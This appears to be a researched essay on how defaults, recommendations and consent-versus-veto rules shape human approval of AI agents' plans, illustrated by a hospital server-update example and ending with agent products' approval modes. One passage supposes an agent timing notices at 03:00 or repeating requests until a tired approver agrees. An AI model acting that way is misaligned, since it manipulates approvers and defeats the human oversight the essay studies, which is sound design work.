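Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the three mechanisms across their 58 comparisons. Two trained coders rated how strongly each default was likely to suggest a recommendation, to feel like the status quo, or to take effort to change. Defaults had larger effects when they scored higher on the first two, but the effort ratings made no difference. The team warned against reading too much into this, because the ratings were rough and few studies varied effort much. Effort does vary in practice. Chile, for instance, went from letting people opt out of donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), interventions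 that changed effort had the largest average effect of the six kinds compared, d = 0.52.

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested whether defaults convey advice, using organ donation and pension enrolment. When people imagined setting the policy, their choice of default reflected their own attitudes. People on the receiving end took the default as a sign of what the policymaker thought they should do. So the default conveyed real information about the policymaker's opinions. Consistent with this, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017) found that defaults have less influence on people who distrust the person who designed the choice.

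Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) found in an experiment that a policy became more attractive when they arbitrarily labelled it the status quo, which is evidence for the effect of the reference point. Such a label requires no effort from anyone, but people could still take it as a hint that the policy had worked.

Following a default can be sensible. Suppose an approver initially thinks an update is as likely to be good as bad, and knows that the hospital's IT department schedules 90% of good updates but only 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad updates, the department would schedule 90 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, so a scheduled update has about an 82% chance of being good. An approver who lets a scheduled update run is not necessarily being careless.

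That reasoning depends on who set the schedule and why. If an agent schedules every update as soon as it comes out, or if the hospital judges the agent by the number of updates it installs, the schedule is no evidence about any particular update, and the chance stays at 50%. When the agent that wrote the plan also sets the default, the default only repeats the judgement that the approver is there to check, so an approver who treats it as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice.

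People can also take a default as advice when none was intended. Madrian and Shea attributed part of the effect in the pension plan to employees treating the default as investment advice. But an employer might choose a low contribution and a safe fund to avoid complaints about smaller pay packets and investment losses, not because they suit a 25-year-old saving for retirement.

Telling people about the default may not change much. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge. If that holds for approvers, adding "We have set this update to install automatically" to the notice would do little to make them examine the plan.

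### When a default backfires

*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) describes two studies in which making an option the default reduced uptake instead of raising it. Narula and colleagues (2014) found that patients were less likely to turn up for a repeat colonoscopy when the clinic had booked the appointment by default. Reiter and colleagues (2012) asked parents a hypothetical question about whether they would let their adolescent sons have the HPV vaccine at school, and fewer agreed when consent was the default.

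A patient who receives a date without asking for one may treat it as provisional and go only if nothing else comes up, while a patient who picked the date has made more of a commitment. Parents, by contrast, may have refused the default to protest against schools imposing a vaccine. An approver might likewise stop an installation because the agent had presumed to schedule it, even if they had no objection to the update itself.

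Roth and colleagues noticed that both cases involved an unpleasant precaution against an unlikely harm. They suspected that people learn from experience to reject such defaults, because the precaution usually has a downside and seems to achieve nothing. To test this, they ran two preregistered online experiments in which people chose between two options 100 times. One option, marked as the recommended default for most users, earned 0.1 points more on average than the other. After each choice, participants saw the results of both options.

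In one condition, the default was better by 0.1 points in every round. In the other, it was one point worse in 90% of rounds and ten points better in the remaining 10%, like insurance against a rare loss. People behaved differently in the two conditions, even though the default's average advantage was the same.

| Share of rounds in which people took the default | Always slightly better | Usually worse, but protects against rare losses |
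|---|---|---|
| First experiment (180 people, who clicked on their choice) | 88% | 36% |
| Second experiment (165 people, with the default preselected) | 89% | 33% |

The default switched sides at random each round, so somebody who ignored the label would have taken the default about half the time. Rates of 36% and 33% therefore mean that people actively avoided it. They learned to do so quickly. In the second experiment, 90% kept the default at first, but by the third round only 38% of those with the protective default did.

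Roth and colleagues explain this by supposing that people rely on a few past experiences. Someone who remembers five rounds has a 41% chance of remembering at least one in which the protection paid off. In the other 59% of cases, the default lost in every round they remember.

Security updates have much the same pattern of drawbacks and benefits. An approver who skips five updates, with a 5% risk of an outage each time, has a 77% chance of no outage and may conclude that skipping is safe. Participants in the experiment saw what the other option would have paid, but a hospital that installs an update rarely finds out when the update has prevented an attack. Approval rates under a veto rule could therefore fall over time if each installation causes a little inconvenience and approvers read the notices.

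The experiments involved small sums and an artificial task. The reversal also requires that people can adopt a rule of following or avoiding the default. If the default were always on the same side, the model that Roth and colleagues use predicts a small effect in the usual direction even after 100 rounds, with people taking the safe option in 46% of cases with the default and 40% without it. The findings suggest that a default's early success is a poor guide to its later success, but they don't show how quickly real approvers would turn against one.

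### Requiring an answer

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its 401(k), and later switched to an opt-in system. The first approach, known as active choice, sets no default. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when employees had to answer. Under the opt-in system, employees took 30 months from joining the company to reach the pattern of saving that active choice produced in three months.

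This suggests that many people who don't sign up are putting off the decision. A default would also get them into the plan, but active choice lets them pick a contribution that suits them. Carroll and colleagues argue that active choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and their needs differ widely. A young employee with debts and an older one with few savings should probably contribute different amounts, so no single default would suit both.

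Requiring people to choose whether to become organ donors, known as active choice, could get nearly as many to agree as presumed consent does, without counting as donors people who have never considered the question. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* attributes this idea to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Consistent with it, nearly as many people in Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment agreed when they had to choose as when they had to opt out.

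People who are required to give an answer may not have one. When Virginia asked residents to state their wishes about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A rule that accepts "undecided" still needs a default for those people, and one that doesn't will record some answers that people don't mean.

Active choice also takes up everyone's time, including that of people who would have been happy with the default. If an agent proposes 40 updates a month and an approver needs five minutes to consider each properly, active choice takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a month. If 38 of the updates are routine and the approver would accept them without hesitation, more than three of those hours go on decisions that a good default would have got right. An approver who is tired of routine questions may also start pressing "Install" without reading, and could then miss a problem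 in the two updates that need attention.

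## When a machine's recommendation becomes the default

Even when the approver has to press one of two equal buttons, the agent can favour one by printing "Recommended" beside it. An approver who presses the other button and turns out to be wrong has to explain to the hospital board both the bad result and the decision to ignore the advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formally model this situation in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They argue that people may treat a recommendation as a default action and be reluctant to depart from it, so the advice changes their choices more than its information justifies. This is a looser sense of "default" than in the pension studies, because a recommendation doesn't determine what happens when no one makes a choice.

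### The cost of disagreeing and being wrong

The model applies to a choice between a safe option and a risky one, so the server example needs a small change. Suppose a new update may clash with the hospital's records software and cause a day's outage, costing £100,000. The approver can install it tonight, which is the risky option, or first test it on a copy of the server, which is the safe one. The test costs £20,000 and always reveals any clash.

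If there is no clash, testing wastes £20,000. This cost of needless caution is c_I in the model. If there is a clash, installing tonight costs £80,000 more than testing would have, and this extra cost is c_II. In units of £20,000, c_I is 1 and c_II is 4.

Let p be the approver's estimate of the chance of a clash. The expected cost is 4 × p for installing and 1 × (1 − p) for testing. The two are equal when p is 0.20, so the approver should install if p is 0.20 or less and test if it is higher. In general, the threshold is c_I / (c_I + c_II), which here is 1 / (1 + 4).

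The approver's estimate already takes the agent's advice into account. The agent may know how the update has behaved at other hospitals, while the approver may know that a contractor altered the records software last year. If the approver's estimate rises from 8% to 15% after they read "I recommend testing first", they have learned from the agent. But 15% is below the 20% threshold, so they should still install the update.

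McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal loss for going against the advice and being wrong. An approver who tests despite a recommendation to install, when there is no clash to find, suffers an extra loss Δ_I. One who installs despite a recommendation to test, and causes an outage, suffers an extra loss Δ_II. The hospital bears neither loss, and neither applies to an approver who follows the advice, even when the advice is wrong.

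| Advice | Extra cost | Threshold formula | Install if the risk is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | c_I / (c_I + c_II) = 1/5 | 20% |
| "Install" | Δ_I = 1 | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) = 2/6 | 33% |
| "Test first" | Δ_II = 3 | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) = 1/8 | 12.5% |

The decisions that change are those where the approver's estimate lies between the old threshold and the new one.

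| Approver's final estimate of the risk | Best for the hospital | After "install" | After "test first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Install | Install | Install |
| 15% | Install | Install | **Test** |
| 25% | Test | **Install** | Test |
| 40% | Test | Test | Test |

At 15%, testing has an expected cost of £17,000 and installing £12,000, so an approver who tests on the agent's advice costs the hospital an extra £5,000 on average. At 25%, testing has an expected cost of £15,000 and installing £20,000, so an approver who installs on the agent's advice loses the same amount. At 10% or 40%, the advice does no harm, because the approver's own estimate is far enough from 20% to outweigh the pressure to agree.

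As the extra penalties grow, approvers follow the advice more often, until they depart from it only when they are certain it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can raise the hospital's expected losses but never lower them, because every choice the pressure reverses was the right one given what the approver knew.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Part of the reluctance to override a recommendation may come from institutions. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who harms a patient may have to show that the treatment was accepted practice, which is easier after following a recommendation. They expect the pressure to be stronger in one direction in many jobs. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may face an outcry if that person commits a crime, but jailing a harmless defendant against advice draws little criticism, because nobody sees how the defendant would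 have behaved if released.

Loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses, leads to the same result. Suppose the approver compares every outcome with what following the advice would have produced, and counts losses λ times as heavily as gains. After the advice to test, installing an update that clashes is a loss of 4 that counts as 4λ, while installing one that doesn't clash is a gain of 1. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this approver chooses exactly as if Δ_I were (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II were (λ − 1) × c_II. If losses count double, the threshold is 33% after "install" and 11% after "test first".

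The two explanations predict the same choices, so an approver's record cannot show which is right. But they call for different responses. A hospital could address fear of an inquiry by promising to judge approvers on what they knew, whether or not they agreed with the agent. That promise would be less help to someone who feels worse about an outage after ignoring advice.

Disagreeing can also be a burden even when the approver turns out to be right, for instance if every override requires a written report. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a separate version of the model. If the approver would pay £5,000 to avoid writing the report, the threshold becomes 25% when the recommendation is "install" and 15% when it is "test first". If the burden is large enough, people follow advice they know to be wrong.

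The conclusion that pressure to agree is harmful assumes that the approver otherwise wants what the hospital wants. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the pressure may help when the approver wants something different. Omission bias is an example. An approver who counts an outage caused by installing as twice as bad as it is, much as Ritov and Baron's students did with deaths from the vaccine, has a c_II of 8 and will install only if the risk is 11% or less. If the agent recommends installing and Δ_I is 1, that threshold rises to 2/10, the 20% that suits the hospital. A recommendation to test would instead lower it to about 8%, further from what suits the hospital.

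### How much the pressure costs

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with an artificial case in which the approver and the agent each hold half of the evidence, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The bad outcome happens exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The approver sees only their own number and the agent's advice. The agent recommends the safe option when its own number is above 0.5. With the costs from the server example, the averages are as follows.

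| Who decides, and with what advice | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|
| Approver without advice | £8,000 |
| Approver with advice and no extra costs | £4,000 |
| Approver with advice, Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 3 | £4,290 |
| Approver who always obeys | £12,500 |

In the model, the agent's advice halves the losses from wrong decisions, and the pressure to agree with it reverses only about 7% of that reduction. The effect is small because the decisions that flip are close calls, where the wrong choice is only a little worse than the right one. But if the approver always agrees, everything the approver knows goes unused, and the hospital would do better without the agent. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about approvers who have nearly stopped disagreeing than about those who are mildly reluctant to disagree.

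The example also shows that the best advice can differ from the agent's best decision when acting alone. Alone, it should test whenever its number is above 0.2. As advice, that rule would produce "test first" 80% of the time and give the approver little information, and the average cost would be £5,440 even with no pressure to agree. The 0.5 rule is better advice because it splits the cases evenly.

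The figures are not forecasts, because half the updates in this artificial setup cause an outage and nobody has measured Δ_I or Δ_II for people who approve software changes.

### Withholding advice in uncertain cases

One remedy is to give the distorting advice less often. If only "test first" has an added downside, the agent should recommend testing slightly less often. In the example, the agent's cut-off moves only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

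McLaughlin and Spiess also consider an agent that gives no recommendation when it is unsure. In the example, it would recommend installing when its number is below one third, testing when it is above two thirds, and nothing in between. For an approver who feels no pressure to agree, the average cost falls from £4,000 to £2,670, because the approver can infer from the lack of a recommendation that the agent's number is in the middle. For the approver with the extra costs, it falls from £4,290 to £2,800, a larger saving because a third of the decisions are now free of pressure.

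The third answer gives the approver no less information than a plain "install" or "test first", but it gives less than the agent's numerical risk estimate would. People can read a high score as advice to play safe even without a written recommendation, so hiding scores near the threshold removes that pressure along with the information.

McLaughlin and Spiess use a second artificial case to show the trade-off. The chance of a bad outcome is the average of the approver's number and the agent's, and both kinds of mistake cost 1. If wrongly ignoring a score above 50% adds a cost of 2, the approver always chooses the safe option when the score is above 50%, whatever else they know. The table gives the avoidable cost per 1,000 decisions. About 333 more is unavoidable, because even the two numbers together leave the outcome uncertain.

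| What the approver sees | Approver who feels no pressure | Approver who always plays safe above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 0 | 21 |
| Every score except the middle 41% | 3 | 7 |
| No scores | 42 | 42 |

Hiding the middle scores removes two-thirds of the damage for the approver who feels pressure and slightly harms the one who doesn't. Hiding every score is worse for both. To choose which scores to hide, a hospital would have to know how strongly its approvers react to advice. The remedy also assumes that approvers take a missing score to mean a middling risk.

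The model also assumes that people use their own knowledge well when the agent leaves the decision to them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. Among these judges, the model describes only the other 10%. For the 90%, pressure to agree would probably improve decisions, and withholding advice would make them worse.

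The January 2024 version of McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is still purely theoretical. A companion paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), contains a preregistered online experiment in which participants earned money for good hiring decisions. The algorithm had data on each applicant's personality type, while participants knew the role. Some participants received recommendations based simply on the algorithm's best prediction, and others received recommendations designed to complement what they knew. Those with complementary recommendations made better decisions than those with simple ones, and also outperformed both people and the algorithm working alone.

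This supports the claim that the best advice can differ from the algorithm's best guess. It isn't evidence that people are personally penalized for disagreeing, because the experiment varied the content of the advice but not the penalty for ignoring it.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

The best field evidence on that question comes from a change in Kentucky law. After an arrest there, a judge decides within a day, in a phone call of a few minutes, whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* dates the state's use of risk assessments in these decisions to 1976. From March 2011, the assessment added up points for things like past failures to appear in court. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

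In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It gave no recommendation for those at high risk and left the scoring unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. Judges could already ask for the risk level that determined the recommendation, so the new law should have changed nothing if a recommendation matters only for the information in it. If it also protects a judge from blame when a released defendant reoffends, releases without money bail should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

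Releases without money bail rose by about 50% relative to the high-risk group, which received no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off of 14 points with those just above it, before and after the law, and found that such releases rose by around 40% for those just below. Both figures are relative, so if judges would otherwise have released 20 of every 100 such defendants without money bail, a 40% increase means they released 28.

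Part of this could be because the law also made discussion of the risk level compulsory, so some judges may have heard it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases, and lowered the estimate of the recommendation's own effect to between 30% and 40% for cases near the cut-off.

A further check covered only people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge who heard "low risk" about such a person learned nothing new, yet releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to information.

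Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation makes a mistake less bad for the decision-maker, because some of the blame shifts to the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess make a slightly different assumption, that ignoring advice makes a mistake worse. Both can lead to the same choices. In the server example, if a recommendation to install halved how bad an outage feels to the approver, c_II would fall from 4 to 2 and the threshold would rise to 1/3, as it does when Δ_I is 1.

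The Kentucky judges may also have complied because the recommendation came from the state legislature, and some may have taken it as a statement of how many people the state wanted released. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases, whereas the recommendation covered about 90%. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set the cut-off below 4 points instead of below 14. The score alone could not determine where the cut-off belonged. An AI agent that recommends an update doesn't have a legislature's authority, so its advice might influence people less.

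Evidence from elections fits the idea that fear of blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. The advice had not become more accurate in those weeks, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, but releasing the wrong person was likely to hurt the judges more politically. In the model, this is a temporary rise in Δ_II.

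A reform can increase compliance without changing the outcome it aims at. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This doesn't contradict Albright, who measured the first bail decision. Some defendants pay money bail and go home, so dropping the payment for them doesn't reduce the jail population. The organ-donor registers showed a similar gap between recorded consent and actual transplants.

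### More acceptance without better judgement

A hospital can easily see that its approvers accept more plans once the agent starts recommending them, but it is harder to see whether they have become better at telling good plans from bad. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separated these two changes with signal detection theory, which describes a yes-or-no judgement in terms of sensitivity (how well a person can tell real cases from false ones) and criterion (how much evidence they require before saying yes).

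The 290 participants, all from the UK, saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. They did 10 rounds with feedback and 10 without. A control group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got hypothesis-based help, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation.

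All three groups that received recommendations required less evidence than the control group before saying that a theme was present. The criterion, which measures how much evidence people require, was 1.16 for the control group. It was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploring tools. The group with hypothesis-based help didn't differ significantly from the control group on this measure. Sensitivity and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

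To see what such shifts mean, suppose everyone has a sensitivity of 1, so that a person shown one real theme and one false theme would pick the real one about 76% of the time.

| Group | Real themes accepted, per 100 | False themes accepted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 5 |
| Recommendation | 32 | 7 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 37 | 9 |

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and it could be a serious one for a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person. But the control group was very reluctant to say yes. If real and false themes were equally common and both errors equally bad, the people in this illustration would be right about 60% of the time without AI and 64% with an explained recommendation. A lower criterion is a problem only when the approver's starting point was about right or already too lenient, whereas someone with omission bias starts out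 too strict.

Following the advice could also produce the shift by itself. If the AI said "present" more often than people working alone, anyone who sometimes deferred to it would also say "present" more often, whether or not they felt reluctant to disagree.

Participants who received plain or explained recommendations lowered their criterion further between the practice rounds and the later ones, while the control group and the group with hypothesis-based help did not. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but did not affect their criterion. Benk and Miller take this to mean that experts are just as susceptible. That goes beyond their evidence, because they tested members of the public on a word puzzle, and what those participants knew about the puzzle is different from what an engineer knows about a server after maintaining it for ten years.

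Hypothesis-based help took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. To use it, the hospital's agent would list the evidence for and against a clash and leave out "I recommend installing".

### Status-quo wording in a chatbot

In Benk and Miller's experiment, the AI's recommendation gave people information as well as suggesting an option. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, tested a change in wording that added no advice. They used a chatbot to ask 756 people questions from a set of three by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. In some versions the chatbot described one of two options as the current state, and in others it described the other that way.

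Before the question, participants did either a simple task with yes-or-no answers or a harder one that required arithmetic and memory. Pilli and Nallur expected the harder task to strengthen status-quo bias. The table gives the share of people who chose an option when the chatbot presented it as the current state, then the share who chose it when the chatbot presented the other option that way.

| Option | After the simple task | After the harder task |
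|---|---|---|
| A 60/40 split of a road-safety budget | 39% and 10% | 54% and 17% |
| A moderate-risk investment | 76% and 79% | 85% and 75% |
| A job at a prestigious college | 61% and 51% | 60% and 48% |

Only the budget question showed a statistically significant bias. The gap widened in all three questions after the harder task, but with about 40 people per cell, each gap has a margin of error of 17 to 21 points. The results are therefore compatible with the harder task having no effect, and also with a moderate bias in the two questions where Pilli and Nallur found none.

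Strong preferences may have outweighed the effect of the wording in the investment question, where about 80% chose the moderate-risk option even when neither option was the current state. Pilli and Nallur suggest that their mostly British participants may not have cared much whether an imaginary American college was on the east or west coast. The earlier replication by Xiao and colleagues found the bias in all three questions.

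### Staying with the decision-maker first assigned

Defaults can also affect who makes the decision. In *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by Brookings, Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people. Each person imagined one of four situations, such as applying for a bank loan or contesting a traffic fine, and was randomly assigned a human or an algorithm as the decisionmaker. The survey gave them details such as cost, speed and accuracy, and asked whether they wanted to stay or switch.

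Of those randomly assigned to start with the algorithm, 62% stayed with it. Of those assigned to start with a human, 58% stayed with the human and 42% switched to the algorithm. The resulting difference of 20 percentage points in who ended up with the algorithm is within the range of 10 to 25 points that seems credible for defaults in general, even though everybody had to answer and nobody could end up with a decision-maker by staying silent.

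Good information about accuracy could lead people to leave the default. When they began with an error-prone human and could switch to an accurate algorithm, 72% switched. Without information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. If a hospital hands routine approvals to an AI reviewer, staff may therefore keep it partly because it is already in place, but they are likely to reconsider if they see that it makes more mistakes than a person would.

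The survey question was hypothetical and concerned who should decide, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the same people would accept a particular plan.

### Calling the plan the default

The most direct test would vary only whether an AI agent's message calls its plan "the default", while keeping the plan, the facts and what happens if the approver doesn't reply the same. None of the studies above does this. Pilli and Nallur's method comes closest, because they changed only how an option was described in a conversation with an AI system. But their chatbot had no plan of its own to promote, and participants had no reason to wonder why it described one option as the current state. An approver might well wonder why an agent calls its own proposal the default, and might trust the agent less as a result.

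Albright's study is the closest in substance, with professional judges, real consequences and nearly unchanged information. But the Kentucky recommendation was a legal one, and judges had to give a spoken reason to override it, so the study leaves open how much a bare label from a software agent would influence anyone.

A good experiment would also include bad plans, because a higher approval rate for good ones is not enough to tell whether approvers are judging well. Suppose that approvers accept 70% of good plans and 30% of bad ones without the label, and 80% and 41% with it. By the measure that Benk and Miller used, they would be accepting more plans without telling good from bad any better. If the label instead raised acceptance of good plans to 80% and left acceptance of bad ones at 30%, they would be telling them apart better.

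## Approval before acting, or action unless vetoed

An agent that waits for approval before acting follows a consent rule, even if it calls its plan "the default". An agent that installs an update at 22:00 unless somebody objects follows a veto rule. Researchers have studied the choice between these rules in cockpits and control rooms for decades, and it now arises whenever somebody lets an AI agent work on their computer.

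### One step apart on the scale

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. The two rules are adjacent levels in the middle of the scale. The table gives five of the levels, following the version in Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), with a message from the hospital's agent for each.

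| Level | What the computer does | Message about the server |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | "An update is available" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | "Shall I install it?" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then goes ahead | "It installs at 22:00 unless you stop it" |
| 7 | Goes ahead, then tells the person | "I installed the update at 22:00" |
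| 8 | Goes ahead and tells the person only if asked | None |

The consent rule is level 5 and the veto rule is level 6. Both give the same result if the approver reads every message, answers in time and judges the update on its merits. If the approver misses a message, the update is not made under the consent rule but goes ahead under the veto rule.

| Rule | Approver's response | Result | Approver | Agent |
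|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Patched | Acts | Acts |
| Consent | No, or no reply | Unpatched | Omits | Omits |
| Veto | Yes, or no reply | Patched | Omits | Acts |
| Veto | No | Unpatched | Acts | Omits |

Saying "no" under the consent rule counts as an omission here because it changes nothing about the server, although, unlike silence, it leaves a record. When a message goes unread under the veto rule and the update causes an outage, only the agent acted that night. The hospital manager who adopted the rule also acted, months earlier, and that one decision applies to every message that anyone later overlooks.

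Whether the veto rule is a good idea depends on what the agent's plans are worth when nobody checks them. Suppose the agent proposes 100 updates and the approver misses 20 of them at random. The approver makes the same decisions on the other 80 under either rule, so the rules differ only on the 20 missed ones. If 90% of the agent's updates are good and each good one saves £3,000 on average, then the missed updates include 18 good ones, worth £54,000 together, and two bad ones.

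| Cost of each bad update | Veto rule compared with consent rule |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | £34,000 better |
| £27,000 | Equal |
| £50,000 | £46,000 worse |

The break-even point is £27,000 however many messages the approver misses. Missing more only increases the difference between the rules. The veto rule is better if the agent's unchecked plans do more good than harm on average. A hospital that appoints an approver because it doubts this should prefer the consent rule.

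The calculation assumes that approvers miss messages at random. An agent that benefits from getting its plans through could send its notices at 03:00, when nobody will object in time. This doesn't work under a consent rule, but the agent could repeat its request until a tired approver says yes.

### What pilots prefer

Aviation researchers call the consent rule management by consent. The veto rule is one form of management by exception, in which the automation can start actions on its own and the pilot steps in when necessary. Olson and Sarter asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent, management by exception or full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control.

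The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, when their workload was high and when the task was not critical. The shift for non-critical tasks fits the calculation for the server, since a mistake in a minor task does little harm. The other two shifts are harder to judge. A busy pilot misses more messages, so the choice of rule matters more, but which rule is better depends only on the quality of the automation.

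The pilots had reason to be wary of automation that acts on its own. In the survey, 78% said automation had surprised them at some point, and many said overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. But the survey shows only what pilots want, and people may want control without using it well.

Olson and Sarter tested that in an experiment with 30 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and the automation could not act on an instruction until the pilot agreed. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction itself contained incompatible goals, and in others, the instruction was sound but the aircraft's systems proposed to carry it out incorrectly.

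The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the faulty action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worst at noticing that the systems had misapplied a sound instruction, and were most likely to miss this when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the systems and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next.

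A hospital approver could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I install the update?" and lists underneath that it will also restart the patient-records database. An approver who has decided in favour of the update may say yes without noticing the restart. The agent has waited for approval, as the consent rule requires, but nobody has considered the restart.

The experiment doesn't show that the veto rule would have done any better, because every pilot worked under the consent rule. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published a direct comparison. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft that were looking for targets. They used manual control, management by consent and management by exception. A decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and the researchers did not tell them which.

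Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both other arrangements. Its effects on workload, situation awareness and trust varied with the number of aircraft and the quality of the aid. Having to answer may have made operators look at each recommendation, whereas under management by exception a bad one could take effect while they were watching another aircraft. But twelve people are too few to say how large the advantage is, and an aid that is wrong one time in twenty is a fairly demanding test. If the aid had been wrong one time in a thousand, the time operators spent approving its recommendations might have outweighed the benefit of catching its errors.

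### Knowing when to step in

The 22:00 notice makes a veto easy because it gives the plan and the deadline. Often a supervisor gets no such notice and must work out alone whether something needs to be stopped. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers intervened only in exceptional situations.

Four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher learned the proposed rules and were given an incident to resolve. In the incident, an aircraft's radio and altitude reporting fail just after it begins to climb. Rush-hour traffic is approaching, and nobody knows how high the aircraft will go or where its pilot intends to land.

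One controller suggested taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would cause a scramble and waste airspace. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would swamp the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the first few aircraft would leave the rest uncontrolled, which could make a collision more likely. The controllers considered a general warning but didn't know enough about the silent aircraft to say anything useful, and in the end one asked whether they had to do anything.

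Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which are in danger. Waiting gives the controller more information but less time, and may mean taking over in the middle of an emergency. An approver watching an agent patch 200 servers faces a smaller version of this problem. If three servers restart slowly, stopping the agent may interrupt a sound update, but waiting may let a bad one reach the other 197.

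An alarm doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the level at which it sounds, and Dekker and Woods argue that designers usually set that level too low or too high. They prefer a machine that continuously reports how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the supervisor can ask questions before taking over. For example, the hospital's agent could report "Three of the first 20 servers needed a second restart" instead of staying silent until an installation fails.

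Experience may not teach supervisors when to intervene either. If a controller steps in early and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the intervention prevented a collision or was unnecessary. Dekker and Woods expect controllers to intervene later and later until a near miss frightens them into intervening early again.

In the study, six people discussed one incident using still pictures of a radar screen, with no time limit, and the system they discussed did not exist. The study explains why a right of veto can be hard to use, but it can't show how often controllers would fail to use it. A 1976 report on automated steel plants offers some support. It found that supervisors often let faults get worse because they weren't sure how their own intervention would interact with the machine's. Their inaction resembles omission bias but isn't an example of it, because omission bias concerns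 people who know what their options would lead to.

### What AI agents do by default

Most agent products started out with some form of the consent rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. When Anthropic introduced a more independent mode in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing defaults as deliberately conservative, because the agent asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could allow or forbid particular commands in advance, or switch off the requests altogether.

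Other products apply the consent rule to some actions and not to others:

- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, combines several approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach on the computer.
- Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch it work, and it declined some high-risk tasks entirely.
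- Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple yes, or hand control back to a person who changes the details of the action.
- LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject an action.

The option to edit matters because an approver who can only say yes or no has to accept the database restart to get the update.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans run in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user or their organisation has already chosen another default. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks whether actions are safe before they run, and the user gets far fewer approval requests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking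 the user for approval. In October 2026, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

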